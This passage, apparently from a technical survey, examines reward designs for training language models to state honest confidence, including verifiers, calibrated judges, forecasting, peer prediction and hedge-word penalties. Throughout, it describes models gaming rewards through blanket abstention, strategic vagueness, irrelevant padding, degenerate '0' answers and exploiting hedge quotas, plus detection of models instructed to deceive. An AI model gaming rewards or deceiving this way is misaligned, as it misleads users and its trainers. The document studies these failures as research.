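Chen, Asai and colleagues scored whole answers instead of separate claims. Their verifier, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compares the answer with retrieved passages and gives 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. An answer therefore loses nothing for claims that the passages neither support nor contradict. This ought to encourage invention, but the researchers dropped training questions for which they had retrieved fewer than three documents, which made errors easier to catch. It also removed many of the questions that are hardest to check.

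Training cut the biographies written by an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6, while correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 53.9, whereas training on VeriScore instead reduced it to 42.2. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the model declined 55.2% of questions. When it had to answer, it was right about as often as before, so training hadn't erased its knowledge.

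These results are good, but the reward oddly gives "I don't know" a score of 1, the same as a right answer, because it contradicts nothing. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore 100%, and the policy never loses reward by declining. In a long answer, an extra claim can only lower the chance of a perfect score. Ten independent claims that are each 95% likely to be right all pass 60% of the time, and twenty such claims all pass 36% of the time.

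The penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps the policy from always declining to answer, and that penalty was small. By the formula for the ideal trained policy, a penalty strength of τ = 0.001 would multiply the odds of declining by e^50 even for an answer that is 95% likely to be right. The trained model was far from that point. The researchers also stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. The model's selective abstention therefore seems to depend on where training stopped as well as on the reward. In a comparison of penalty strengths, the weaker penalty produced short, uninformative answers.

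They also tried rewarding the policy for the share of its claims that nothing contradicted. The policy then produced correct statements that were less relevant to the question.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used both the VeriScore reward and the no-contradiction reward as baselines. On VeriScore's full formula, neither raised scores much for Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. Both added one or two points for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 6.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. The formula gives credit for the number of supported claims, so a policy that improves by cutting claims gains less on it. The paper's own method marks each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable and trains the model to build its answer from the reliable steps. It added 10.3 points for Llama. Since VeriScore supplied both the labels and the test scores, some of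 this gain could come from learning what is easy to find on Google.

None of this work measured whether a hedge in the answer matched the policy's confidence. The policies made fewer false claims and, in some cases, declined more often. A reader still couldn't tell an answer with a 65% chance of being right from one with a 95% chance.

### A judge that gives a probability

Not every verifier needs a search engine. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a policy on a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. The judge is a 27-billion-parameter language model with an added component that reads probabilities from its internal activations. It sees the question and the answer, but no answer key. The researchers ask it whether the final answer is correct or incorrect, ask again with the options reversed, and average the two results to remove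 any preference for one position. They then adjust the average with

r = σ(A × logit(p) + B)

where p is the averaged probability, logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)) and σ is its inverse. They chose A and B to fit 1,024 labelled answers from other models, and kept them fixed during training. The adjusted probability r is the reward.

They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, changing only the reward.

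| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge did as well as the answer key, to within about two points. On the policy's own answers during training, the calibrated judge had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge that used the same model's next-word probabilities. The difference in accuracy between the two judges was within the noise.

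The judge did worse on problems the policy usually failed. In a separate run on those problems, it gave answers an average probability of 28% of being right, but only 17% were. Accuracy after training was 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training used the answer key, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest refitting A and B on about a hundred hard examples. That should lower the average probability, but it can't improve the judge's ability to recognise right answers to problems that are too hard for it.

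These results call for caution, partly because the researchers work for FuturixAI, which built the judge, and trained each policy only once and only on mathematics. The judge was also about 16 times the size of the policy and could probably solve many of the problems itself, which makes it closer to an answer key than to a rater who cannot check. A developer training its strongest model has no larger model to use as the judge. In tests on fixed sets of answers, over 90% of the answers the judge rated above 90% were right on general knowledge and following instructions, but only 76% were right on graduate-level science and 74% on code. It may have done badly on code because it read the programs without running them.

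They didn't test hedged answers either. Using r directly as the reward trains the policy to give the answer the judge considers most likely, with no reward for expressing doubt. To get honest confidence, a designer could score the policy's stated probability against r, as in proxy scoring. The policy would then learn to state the judge's average probability, which on the hard problems would mean stating 28% for answers that are right 17% of the time. The designer should also run the matched-pair audit on the judge, since good calibration on plain answers doesn't show that it treats "1887" and "I think it was 1887" alike.

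### Waiting for the event

A forecast eventually gets a label that doesn't depend on anybody's judgement. If the policy gives a 65% chance that a bill will pass by June, the designer can wait until June and apply the Brier score. *a* and *b* are close to zero, except when the wording is disputed.

Developers can avoid most of the wait by using events that happened after the policy's training data ended. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market, along with news headlines. It matched OpenAI's older o1 model in accuracy and was much better calibrated. The method depends on keeping later news out of the prompt, because a policy that has seen the result can earn a perfect score by stating it with 100% confidence.

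Forecasting questions also prevent strategic vagueness. Whoever writes the question fixes the claim and the date, so the policy can choose only the probability. A designer could use the same format for factual questions by asking "Did the bridge open in 1887?" and requiring a probability, though somebody would first have to pick the year.

A single outcome is a noisy label, since an event with a 65% chance doesn't happen 35% of the time. If a policy assigns 76% when it should assign 65%, the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 75 resolved questions. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also distorts confidence most when responses share one outcome, as all the responses to a forecasting question do.

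The larger uncertainty is whether a policy that learns honesty from forecasting will also be honest about facts it may only half-remember, such as when a bridge opened. Forecasting trains it to weigh incomplete evidence about the future, and it could do that well but still be poor at judging its own memory. Unless someone finds a record of the bridge's opening, no later event will show whether its answer was right.

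### When the search finds nothing, or finds a mistake

Verifiers help most when several independent sources state the fact and the rater had no time to look it up. They help much less when the sources copy one another. If twenty websites repeat a popular guidebook's wrong date of 1891, a search-based verifier will mark "1891" as supported and the correct date, "1887", as contradicted every time. A human rater who guessed would sometimes have accepted the correct date.

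The designer can measure how common this is by seeding questions whose answers come from records the verifier can't search, and grouping the results by how much information about each subject is on the web.

When the search finds nothing on some claims, an expert can check a random sample of them, as with claims a rater marks "cannot tell". Suppose the verifier settles 40 of 100 claims. If the expert checks six of the other 60, and each of those verdicts counts ten times, the policy again scores best by reporting its honest 65%. But the score is noisier, because these 46 verdicts give only about as much precision as 16 ordinary ones spread over all the claims. If the expert checks 20 instead, and each counts three times, the precision is that of about 45 ordinary verdicts. This works only if the expert can find the truth. If the only record of the opening burned with the station, the expert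 will also write "not found".

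## Scoring answers against other models' answers

If no record of the bridge's opening survives, a designer can still ask other models when it opened. Those models may be wrong too, so their answers can't serve as labels, but they contain some information about the truth. Peer prediction is a family of scoring methods that use this information without deciding who is right. They reward an answer by how much it helps predict another respondent's answer.

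### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme rewards two respondents whenever their answers match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a computer game in which two players label the same picture and score if their labels agree. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by writing "lynx", because the other player probably can't tell which kind it is. A policy rewarded for agreement would be strategically vague for the same reason, writing "late nineteenth century" instead of "1887".

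Rewarding answers for matching other answers also discourages people from reporting anything unusual. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience can work out that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good one. If she earns money for matching the next buyer's report, she can expect to earn more by falsely reporting a good experience.

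They turn her report into a forecast of the other buyer's report and score that forecast. If she reports "bad", the forecast gives a 54% chance that the other buyer will report "good", and if she reports "good", it gives 71%. Under the logarithmic score, she scores −0.69 on average if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies. So she does best by telling the truth, as long as she expects the other buyer to be honest.

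To compute these forecasts, the designer has to know all the probabilities in advance. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, also from 2004, avoids this by asking each respondent for an answer and a guess at how many others will give each answer. Answers that turn out more common than people predicted score well. Suppose 30% of respondents say 1887, when they typically predicted 15%, and 70% say 1891, when they predicted 85%. The first group earns ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 and the second ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19, so a minority answer can win. (A second part of the score rewards accurate guesses about the others.)

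*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested this by asking people whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which were invented. The score heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented items, and people whose pay depended on the score made fewer such claims. This is encouraging because designers want something similar from a language model. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* reviews more than 25 such methods and finds the evidence for them sparse and weak, mainly because people can't follow how the scores work. A language model doesn't need to follow them, since training adjusts it to whatever earns reward.

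### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question, and each pair of them then goes through three steps:

1. A separate model, the expert, reads the question and assigns a probability to the answer that one of the pair, the target, actually gave.
2. The expert does this again after reading the answer of the other model, the source.
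3. The source earns log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

The models swap roles until each has been the source for every other model. A model's score is its average reward as a source, calculated without checking which answers are right. The expert's prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob, and gives their answers to three earlier questions and Alice's answer to the new one. The researchers then measure the probability the expert assigns to Bob's answer.

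In their presentation slides, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle to show why knowing the right answer should help someone predict other people's answers. The puzzle asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The answer is four, but many people say three. Someone who knows it is four can guess that others will say three, whereas someone who believes it is three is unlikely to predict that others will say four.

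To see how the score would treat a hedge, suppose the bridge opened in either 1887 or 1891. The expert at first gives the two years equal probability, and the target names the right year 80% of the time. The expert has learned that the source's unhedged dates are right 90% of the time and its "65% likely" dates 65% of the time. After reading an unhedged "1887", the expert gives the target a 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% chance of saying 1887.

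| Source's answer | Forecast that target says 1887 | Reward if it does | Reward if it says 1891 | Average if source is 65% sure | Average if source is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1887." | 74% | 0.39 | −0.65 | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| "1887, about 65% likely." | 59% | 0.17 | −0.20 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| "I don't know." | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A source that is 65% sure scores best by saying so, while one that is 90% sure scores best by giving the date without a hedge. "Some time in the late nineteenth century" earns no points because it fits both years, even though the rater in the running example accepted it more often than any other answer.

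These incentives are right but weak. The honest hedge earns only 0.016 more than "I don't know", while the reward for a single hedged answer has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so it would take around 480 scored answers for that advantage to reach two standard errors. Real answers add more noise, because the expert has to predict the target's whole text. Qiu and colleagues note that the reasoning makes up most of that text and therefore dominates the score.

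### What the theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can raise its expected score by being dishonest if all the other models and experts are honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The proof uses the fact that the expected score equals the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Leaving out or distorting part of an answer can't increase this mutual information.

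The theorem assumes a shared prior: all the models and experts agree, before seeing any answers, on how likely each combination of answers is. A second theorem drops this assumption but requires a large pool of models and experts whose priors are independent draws from one population and differ only within limits. Suppose there are two possible answers, one model's answer never changes the probability of another's by more than a factor of 2.7, and priors differ by no more than the same factor. The stated bound then requires about 2,800 models and as many experts to be 95% sure that dishonesty gains a model at most 0.05, which is about what the honest hedge gained over the flat date. Smaller pools may work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

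Peer prediction can reward discrimination, but it doesn't ensure that "65%" means 65%. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of these methods, telling the truth can never score strictly higher than certain arrangements in which respondents swap the meanings of their answers. Models are unlikely to swap the meanings of "1887" and "1891", but the meanings of confidence levels can shift more easily. If every model wrote "90% likely" when it was 65% sure and "99% likely" when it was 90% sure, an expert that had learned this habit would make the same forecasts, and the scores wouldn't change. A designer would therefore still need some labelled questions to calibrate the numbers.

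Empty answers can also form an equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that in the original method, everyone can give the same report whatever they know, and that honesty typically isn't the highest-scoring equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues' score improves on this by giving identical answers zero, and *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) does the same in a betting market. But if every model always writes "I don't know", a model that switches to "1887" still scores zero, because its date doesn't help predict an answer the expert already expects. No model gains by switching alone, even though all of them would score higher if they were all honest.

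### Why a few hedging words aren't enough

A designer might let models choose only between "sure" and "unsure", and reward them for agreeing. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) show in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* what can go wrong when respondents know more than the available answers can express. In their example, two graders receive noisy measurements of an essay's quality, where zero is average, and each should report "high" if their measurement is above 0.1. A grader who measures 0.11 thinks there is only a 48% chance that the other's measurement is above 0.1, so "low" is the better report. Once graders near the line do this, the threshold they use rises to perhaps 0.13, then 0.16, and eventually everyone reports "low" for every essay. Models rewarded for agreement could drift in the same way until they called every date "unsure".

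One remedy is to take the rate at which respondents agree on the same question and subtract the rate at which they agree on unrelated questions. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) does this when scoring sources claim by claim. Two models that always write "unsure" agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they score 0. If honest models agree 70% of the time on the same question and 50% on unrelated ones, they score 0.2.

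Frongillo and colleagues find that a similar subtraction can stop the drift, but often leaves only one stable threshold, which depends on how the respondents' information is distributed. The designer then couldn't choose to have "sure" start at 75%, for example. Collecting finer reports and converting them to two categories afterwards gives the designer more control, which is another reason to ask for a percentage.

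### Tests on models told to deceive

In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert with only 135 million parameters. The copies answered questions from a set of about 37,000 covering 85 subjects. They fine-tuned a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, one with a high peer score and one with a low one. The second stage recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on a judge model's judgments, whether the judge had 135 million or seven billion parameters.

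The same training can undo deliberate deception when most of the pool is honest. But it barely affected an ordinary Llama model, so there is little sign that it makes a normal model more truthful.

In separate tests, Qiu and colleagues checked whether the scores distinguished honest copies of a model from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked with a size gap of more than 100 times. They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror relies on a witness much more than a juror who can work out the answer, so a lying witness does much more damage to the weak juror's forecast and earns a much lower score.

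A large gap in size doesn't always help, though. With a three-billion-parameter Qwen expert, the honest copy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the deceptive copy on only 44% of questions. With a seven-billion-parameter expert and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the honest copy did so on 81%.

Detecting deception is also easier than detecting error. This table shows how closely the scores tracked whether answers were correct. (Correlations of this kind tend to be low, because an answer can only be right or wrong.)

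| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, right answers tended to get lower peer scores than wrong ones. A designer with a capable judge should therefore use it, and consider peer prediction only if every available judge is much weaker than the policy.

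How closely peer scores match accuracy also depends on the subject. When Qiu and colleagues compared average peer scores with average accuracy, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, which would include a question about when a railway bridge opened.

None of these experiments tested hedged wording. The deceptive models were instructed to give convincing falsehoods, and a filter removed anything resembling a caveat so that no answer would reveal that it was false. Before using the method, a designer should run the matched-pair audit on the expert and record how far its forecasts move. If "about 65% likely" moves them as far as a date stated without a hedge, the policy gains nothing by hedging. That could easily happen with a tiny expert given only three earlier answers from the source.

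### When the other models make the same mistake

The theorem guarantees that models will report what they believe, but they may all share the same false belief. Training models on similar data makes the assumption of a shared prior more realistic, but it also makes shared mistakes more likely.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though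 at least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models shared confident errors, but on only 46 questions.

Suppose two models each give the right date for 65% of bridges. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over five wrong dates, a date they agree on is right 95% of the time. If they choose the same wrong date in 87% of the cases where both are wrong, this falls to 80%. If they also tend to fail on the same bridges, so that both are right on 55% and both wrong on 25%, it falls to 72%, only 7 points above the accuracy of either model alone.

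Shared errors can give the wrong answer a higher score. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tests with four models and a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the pool. Honest models did better with a 360-million-parameter expert, though results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. The deceptive models had been instructed to lie, but a popular misconception could have the same effect.

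A model may score badly when it is the only one with the right answer. Suppose 90% of models repeat a guidebook's date of 1891, but the policy has access to the railway company's minutes and gives 1887 a probability near 100%. The minutes don't help predict the other models' answers, so a perfect expert would still give 1891 a 90% probability after reading "1887", and the correct answer would score zero. An expert that gave the answer more weight might lower that probability to 70%, and the policy would then lose 0.12 on average. It would lose almost nothing by repeating "1891".

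If the expert hadn't heard of the guidebook, the policy could earn more by writing "most sources say 1891", because that helps predict the other answers. An honest answer could mention this and still give 1887, but it would be rewarded for reporting the popular error, not for correcting it.

### When a model agrees with itself

Another approach avoids running other models by using only the policy's own answers. *SeRL* (2025) samples several answers to each question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards every answer that matches it. If the policy answers "1887" 65% of the time, that will nearly always be the most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not that answer is right.

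Rewarding agreement is especially harmful to honest hedging because it destroys a useful sign of correctness. In Matta and colleagues' experiment, agreement among a model's samples predicted correctness much better than the model's stated confidence did. Once training has rewarded agreement, the samples agree on everything, so their agreement no longer shows whether the policy learned a date or guessed it.

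The policy can also make its answers agree by giving the same empty answer each time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with a majority-vote reward. By step 846, the model was giving "0" as its final answer to unrelated problems and receiving full reward. In one case, it wrote "0" after its reasoning had reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams of sucrose.

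*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain why majority voting can sometimes replace a verifier. It examines whether reward errors across a batch of questions push the model in a common direction. Errors that push in different directions may largely cancel out, which could protect accuracy but wouldn't protect honest doubt, because every majority vote, right or wrong, pushes the model towards certainty.

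Using several different models may help. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and used the last answer as a reference. Training changed each model by an amount that depended on how well its response predicted this reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. They trained the models on the same problems they tested them on, though without the correct answers, and didn't measure hedging. It is also unclear why the method works, because their formula trains the earlier models on their own responses, and most strongly on those that predict the reference worst.

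A designer who wants to use self-agreement could take samples from a frozen copy of the policy and score stated confidence against the share of samples that agree with the answer, as in proxy scoring. If a date appeared in 65% of the samples, the policy would score highest by calling it "65% likely", and training wouldn't erase the disagreement that the score relies on. But if the frozen copy had memorised the guidebook, 1891 would appear in every sample, and the policy would learn to state that date with 100% confidence.

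## Making vague answers cost more than honest hedges

Peer prediction gives no credit for "some time in the late nineteenth century" when the range fits every candidate year, but its scores on general knowledge are too unreliable to train on. More dependable scoring methods compare an answer with the truth, but most of them don't penalize vagueness, because a vaguer claim is more often true.

The policy gives a station on the same line as the bridge a 65% chance of having opened in the 1850s and a 99% chance of having opened in the nineteenth century. The table shows what each answer earns on average if the designer checks only whether it is true.

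| Score | "In the 1850s, 65% likely" | "In the nineteenth century, 99% likely" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if true | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 1 point if true, −3 if false | −0.40 | 0.96 |
| RLCR (1 point if true, plus the Brier score) | 0.42 | 0.98 |

The vague answer wins every time. It is also perfectly calibrated, so a calibration test would find nothing wrong with it.

Vague answers can also raise scores on real tests. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) graded answers to SimpleQA's short factual questions, and accepted a less specific answer if it was relevant and consistent with the correct one. A small Llama model then beat GPT-4o on factuality by answering less specifically. When it was asked where Pepi Litman was born, "Kiev" was wrong, and so was a major cultural centre "in central or eastern Ukraine". A major cultural centre in Ukraine was correct.

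For a short question, the designer can require a set level of precision, such as a decade or a year. Long answers are harder to score because nobody has fixed in advance which details they should contain. A general bonus for detail encourages padding, as Chen and colleagues found when their policy added true statements that were barely relevant to the question. The score has to penalize an answer for the particular details it leaves out.

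### What a judge's overall score does to captions

The most direct evidence comes from image captioning, where the judge can check every claim against the image. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write long captions, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. In two of the runs, the judge gave each caption a single mark out of ten, with or without a reference caption for comparison.

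False claims fell quickly in both runs, but the captions also became much shorter and left out more of what the images showed. Both problems were worse without the reference caption. On a separate captioning test, the average score fell from 69.5 before this training to 67.9 with the reference and 65.8 without it. The score for counting objects fell further, from 44.1 to 37.0 with the reference and 31.1 without it. An exact count is easy to get wrong, so "several people" is safer to write than "seven people".

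The captions shrank partly because the researchers told the judge to penalise invention more than omission. But the researchers also told it to reward coverage and penalise strategic hedging, and the captions still got shorter. So even a rater who can check everything may reward an answer for saying less.

The alternative in *ClaimDiff-RL* scores separate claims:

1. The judge compares the policy's caption with a reference caption, which Gemini also wrote, and lists the differences.
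2. It checks each difference against the image, since the reference may be wrong too.
3. It records any error in either caption and rates it as major (a false claim), medium (a missing or incomplete detail) or minor (a matter of style).
4. A formula turns the errors into a reward.

With the default weights of 1.6, 1.25 and 1 for the three kinds of error, the main version of the reward is

0.5 − 0.5 × (E − E_ref) / (1.6 × D)

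where E and E_ref are the weighted errors in the policy's caption and the reference, and D is the number of differences. Suppose the two captions of a bridge photograph differ in five places. The policy's caption gives the wrong number of arches (1.6) and omits a date stone (1.25), while the reference omits a boat (1.25). The reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × (2.85 − 1.25) / 8 = 0.4.

Omissions are now penalized, so the policy has to weigh them against the risk of a false claim. Suppose the reference mentions a detail that has probability p of being correct as the policy would state it. If the judge catches every error, the penalty is 1.25 for leaving the detail out and 1.6 × (1 − p) on average for stating it, so the policy should state it whenever p is above about 22%. The researchers tried three sets of weights, and the results moved in the direction this calculation predicts.

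| Weights (minor, medium, major) | State a detail if p is above | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 22% | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 25% | 1.32 | 0.92 |

A designer can therefore choose how cautious to make the model. The claim-by-claim reward also raised the average score on the captioning test to 71.5 and the counting score to 49.8. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, because full marks would favour captions too short or noncommittal to differ from anything.

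The method relies on the reference caption to show what is missing. Without it, the judge found 0.44 missing facts per caption in the same model's captions, instead of 0.80. The method also relies on having something to check the captions against, in this case the picture. Three human experts agreed with 87% of the roughly 300 judge labels they reviewed, but they and the judge could all see the picture. For an undocumented bridge, a reference answer could suggest that a date was missing, but nobody could check whether the date was right.

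### Counting hedging words

A policy can also dodge errors by writing "possibly red" or "red or orange". The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* has instructions to treat this as an error if the image clearly shows the colour. The researchers added a cruder safeguard that multiplies the reward by

exp(−0.1 × max(0, n − f))

where n is the number of hedging expressions in the caption and f is a free quota of one for every 90 words. The list of expressions includes "probably", "might be", "appears", "around" and "hard to tell", as well as many uses of "or". A 200-word caption gets two free hedges. If it contains five, the reward falls by 26%.

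Hedging expressions made up 1.75% of words without the penalty and 0.89% with it. False claims per caption hardly changed (1.60 without the penalty, 1.52 with it), and neither did missing facts (0.76 and 0.80), so the policy could apparently drop about half its hedges without much effect on accuracy. Nobody measured whether it dropped the right ones, meaning those on claims it was likely to get right.

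Counting hedge words can penalize honest doubt along with evasion. The free quota of one hedge per 90 words is meant to allow for occasional natural uncertainty, but it grows with the length of the text regardless of how uncertain the policy is. The quota works out to 1.1% of words, and the trained model's rate ended up just below that, as one would expect if the policy had learned to use its full quota.

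This matters more for obscure facts than for photographs, where most things are plain to see. Suppose a 180-word answer about a branch line makes six claims, each 65% likely to be right. An honest answer hedges all six, but the quota covers only two, so the reward falls by a third. The policy can recover the loss by stating four of the claims without hedging, or by rewording its doubts in ways the list doesn't cover.

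The list of hedging words also penalizes the more informative answer to the bridge question. "1887, about 65% likely" loses 10% because it contains "about" and a one-line answer has no free quota. The vaguer "In the nineteenth century" loses nothing because it contains no hedging words. Counting hedging words can reduce habitual hedging, but a designer who has a label for each claim would do better to score the stated confidence against that label.

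### Scoring the reader's forecast

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, score a text by what it lets a reader predict. The policy writes a paragraph on some subject. A reader who sees only that paragraph then assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question about the subject. The policy's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer.

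For the station, suppose there are four possible decades, from the 1840s to the 1870s. The policy gives the 1850s a 65% chance and divides the other 35% equally. (This ignores the 1% chance of another century.) The reader takes any stated probability at face value and spreads the rest evenly. An honest hedge then earns, on average,

0.65 × ln 0.65 + 0.35 × ln 0.117 = −1.03

because each of the other three decades gets 11.7%. The table compares this with other answers, and with what they would earn if the policy had no idea which decade was right.

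| Text | Reader's probability for the 1850s | Average score if the policy is 65% sure | Average score if it has no idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 1850s, about 65% likely" | 65% | −1.03 | −1.72 |
| "The 1850s or 1860s, about 77% likely" | 38% | −1.24 | −1.55 |
| "In the nineteenth century" | 25% | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| "The 1850s, 95% likely" | 95% | −1.47 | −3.08 |

A policy that is 65% sure scores best by saying so, while one with no idea scores best by being vague. A score based on wording alone cannot distinguish these cases. An answer that names two decades is penalized about half as much as a fully vague one. However, moderate exaggeration is penalized only slightly. If the policy that is 65% sure claimed 80%, it would earn −1.09, and it would have to claim more than about 93% before the vague answer scored higher.

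The choice of question matters as much as the scoring formula. If the reader only has to name the century, "in the nineteenth century" works as well as an exact date. Band and colleagues turned trivia questions with known answers into open requests for a paragraph. The policy saw only the request, not the original question, so it had to include whatever details a reader might need.

They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, they sampled many paragraphs per request and had a stronger model merge them into one that expressed confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. They fine-tuned Llama on the merged paragraphs to give it some ability to express doubt. Second, they trained it by reinforcement learning with the forecast reward, using two small models in place of the reader. One listed the possible answers it found in a paragraph, and the other gave each a probability.

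Those probabilities did not have to add up to 100%, so the reward included a penalty for any difference from that total. Without the penalty, a paragraph that led the stand-in reader to double every probability would gain an unearned 0.69 points.

Readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the trained model's paragraphs than from those of a model trained for correctness alone, and the trained model was at least as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers. The forecasts covered a wide range of probabilities, so the calibration did not come from stating the average accuracy every time. With simulated readers, the gains carried over to science and biomedical questions.

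The hedging model showed a sign of vagueness outside its training task, when the models wrote biographies. A checker judged each claim separately, and no reader had to use the claims. After only the first stage of training, the hedging model was already more accurate than the one trained for correctness. Band and colleagues attribute this to its less precise claims, which still counted as correct. In their example biography, of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model trained for correctness gave six dates or decades. The fully trained hedging model gave none, but called it "certain" that he had had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars.

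That may have been honest, if the model didn't know the dates. The text can't settle it.

This method also needs correct answers to score the reader against. As with RLCR, the hope is that habits learned on checkable questions carry over to questions without an answer key.

Later work has borrowed parts of the idea. *CapRL* (2025) rewards a caption when a language model that cannot see the image answers questions about it correctly using the caption. This penalizes vagueness but not overconfidence. In the station example, a reader who must pick one decade is right 65% of the time after "the 1850s", whether or not the answer is hedged, and 25% of the time after "the nineteenth century". *LoVeC* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the confidence stated in long factual texts, and reports that the gains extend to unfamiliar subjects and short answers.

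### Training on a listener's reaction

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, simplify the reader's forecast to a decision to accept or reject the answer. They sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions and had a second model, the listener, judge how convincing each one sounded. To keep the listener from using its own knowledge, they removed the answer itself from the text it read. They then ranked the outcomes, using the known answers:

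1. right and accepted, or wrong and rejected
2. right and rejected
3. wrong and accepted

Training on pairs of responses from this ranking taught the policy to sound sure when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong.

The effect on people was large. Five crowdworkers judged Mistral-7B's answers to 100 questions before and after training, leaving out questions they already knew the answers to. They accepted 47% fewer wrong answers after training (17, down from 32), while the number of right answers they accepted barely changed (30, down from 31). The error rate *a* fell from about 0.76 to 0.41 and *b* rose from 0.16 to 0.19, so the gap 1 − *a* − *b* grew from 0.08 to 0.40. The crowdworkers did better because the wording of the answers now helped them tell right from wrong, not because they had learned anything about the subjects.

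Some of that gain probably came from the model answering fewer questions. On a larger set of trivia questions, Mistral's abstention rate rose from 0.8% to 25%, though no training example contained an abstention. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, truthfulness rose from 0.27 to 0.55 and informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Training for correctness alone gave a truthfulness of 0.39 and an informativeness of 0.97.

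The trained model mostly abstained on questions that the untrained model tended to get wrong, which suggests real doubt. But in one published example, the models were asked which number one single came from a Diana Ross album. The untrained model correctly named "Upside Down", while the trained model replied that it wasn't familiar with her work.

The ranking itself does little to prevent this. A wrong answer that the listener rejects ranks as high as a right answer that the listener accepts, so an absurd answer in a doubtful tone gets top marks, much as it does under the Brier score alone. The ranking also doesn't depend on how detailed an answer is. The answer key is what protects against vagueness, because it counted a response as right only if it exactly matched an accepted answer. With a more forgiving key, "in the nineteenth century" in a confident tone would rank at the top.

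### Letting a fixed rule choose the level of detail

Vagueness is strategic only if it increases the policy's reward. A developer can stop the policy from choosing how vague to be by setting a rule for how specific each claim should be and applying it after training.

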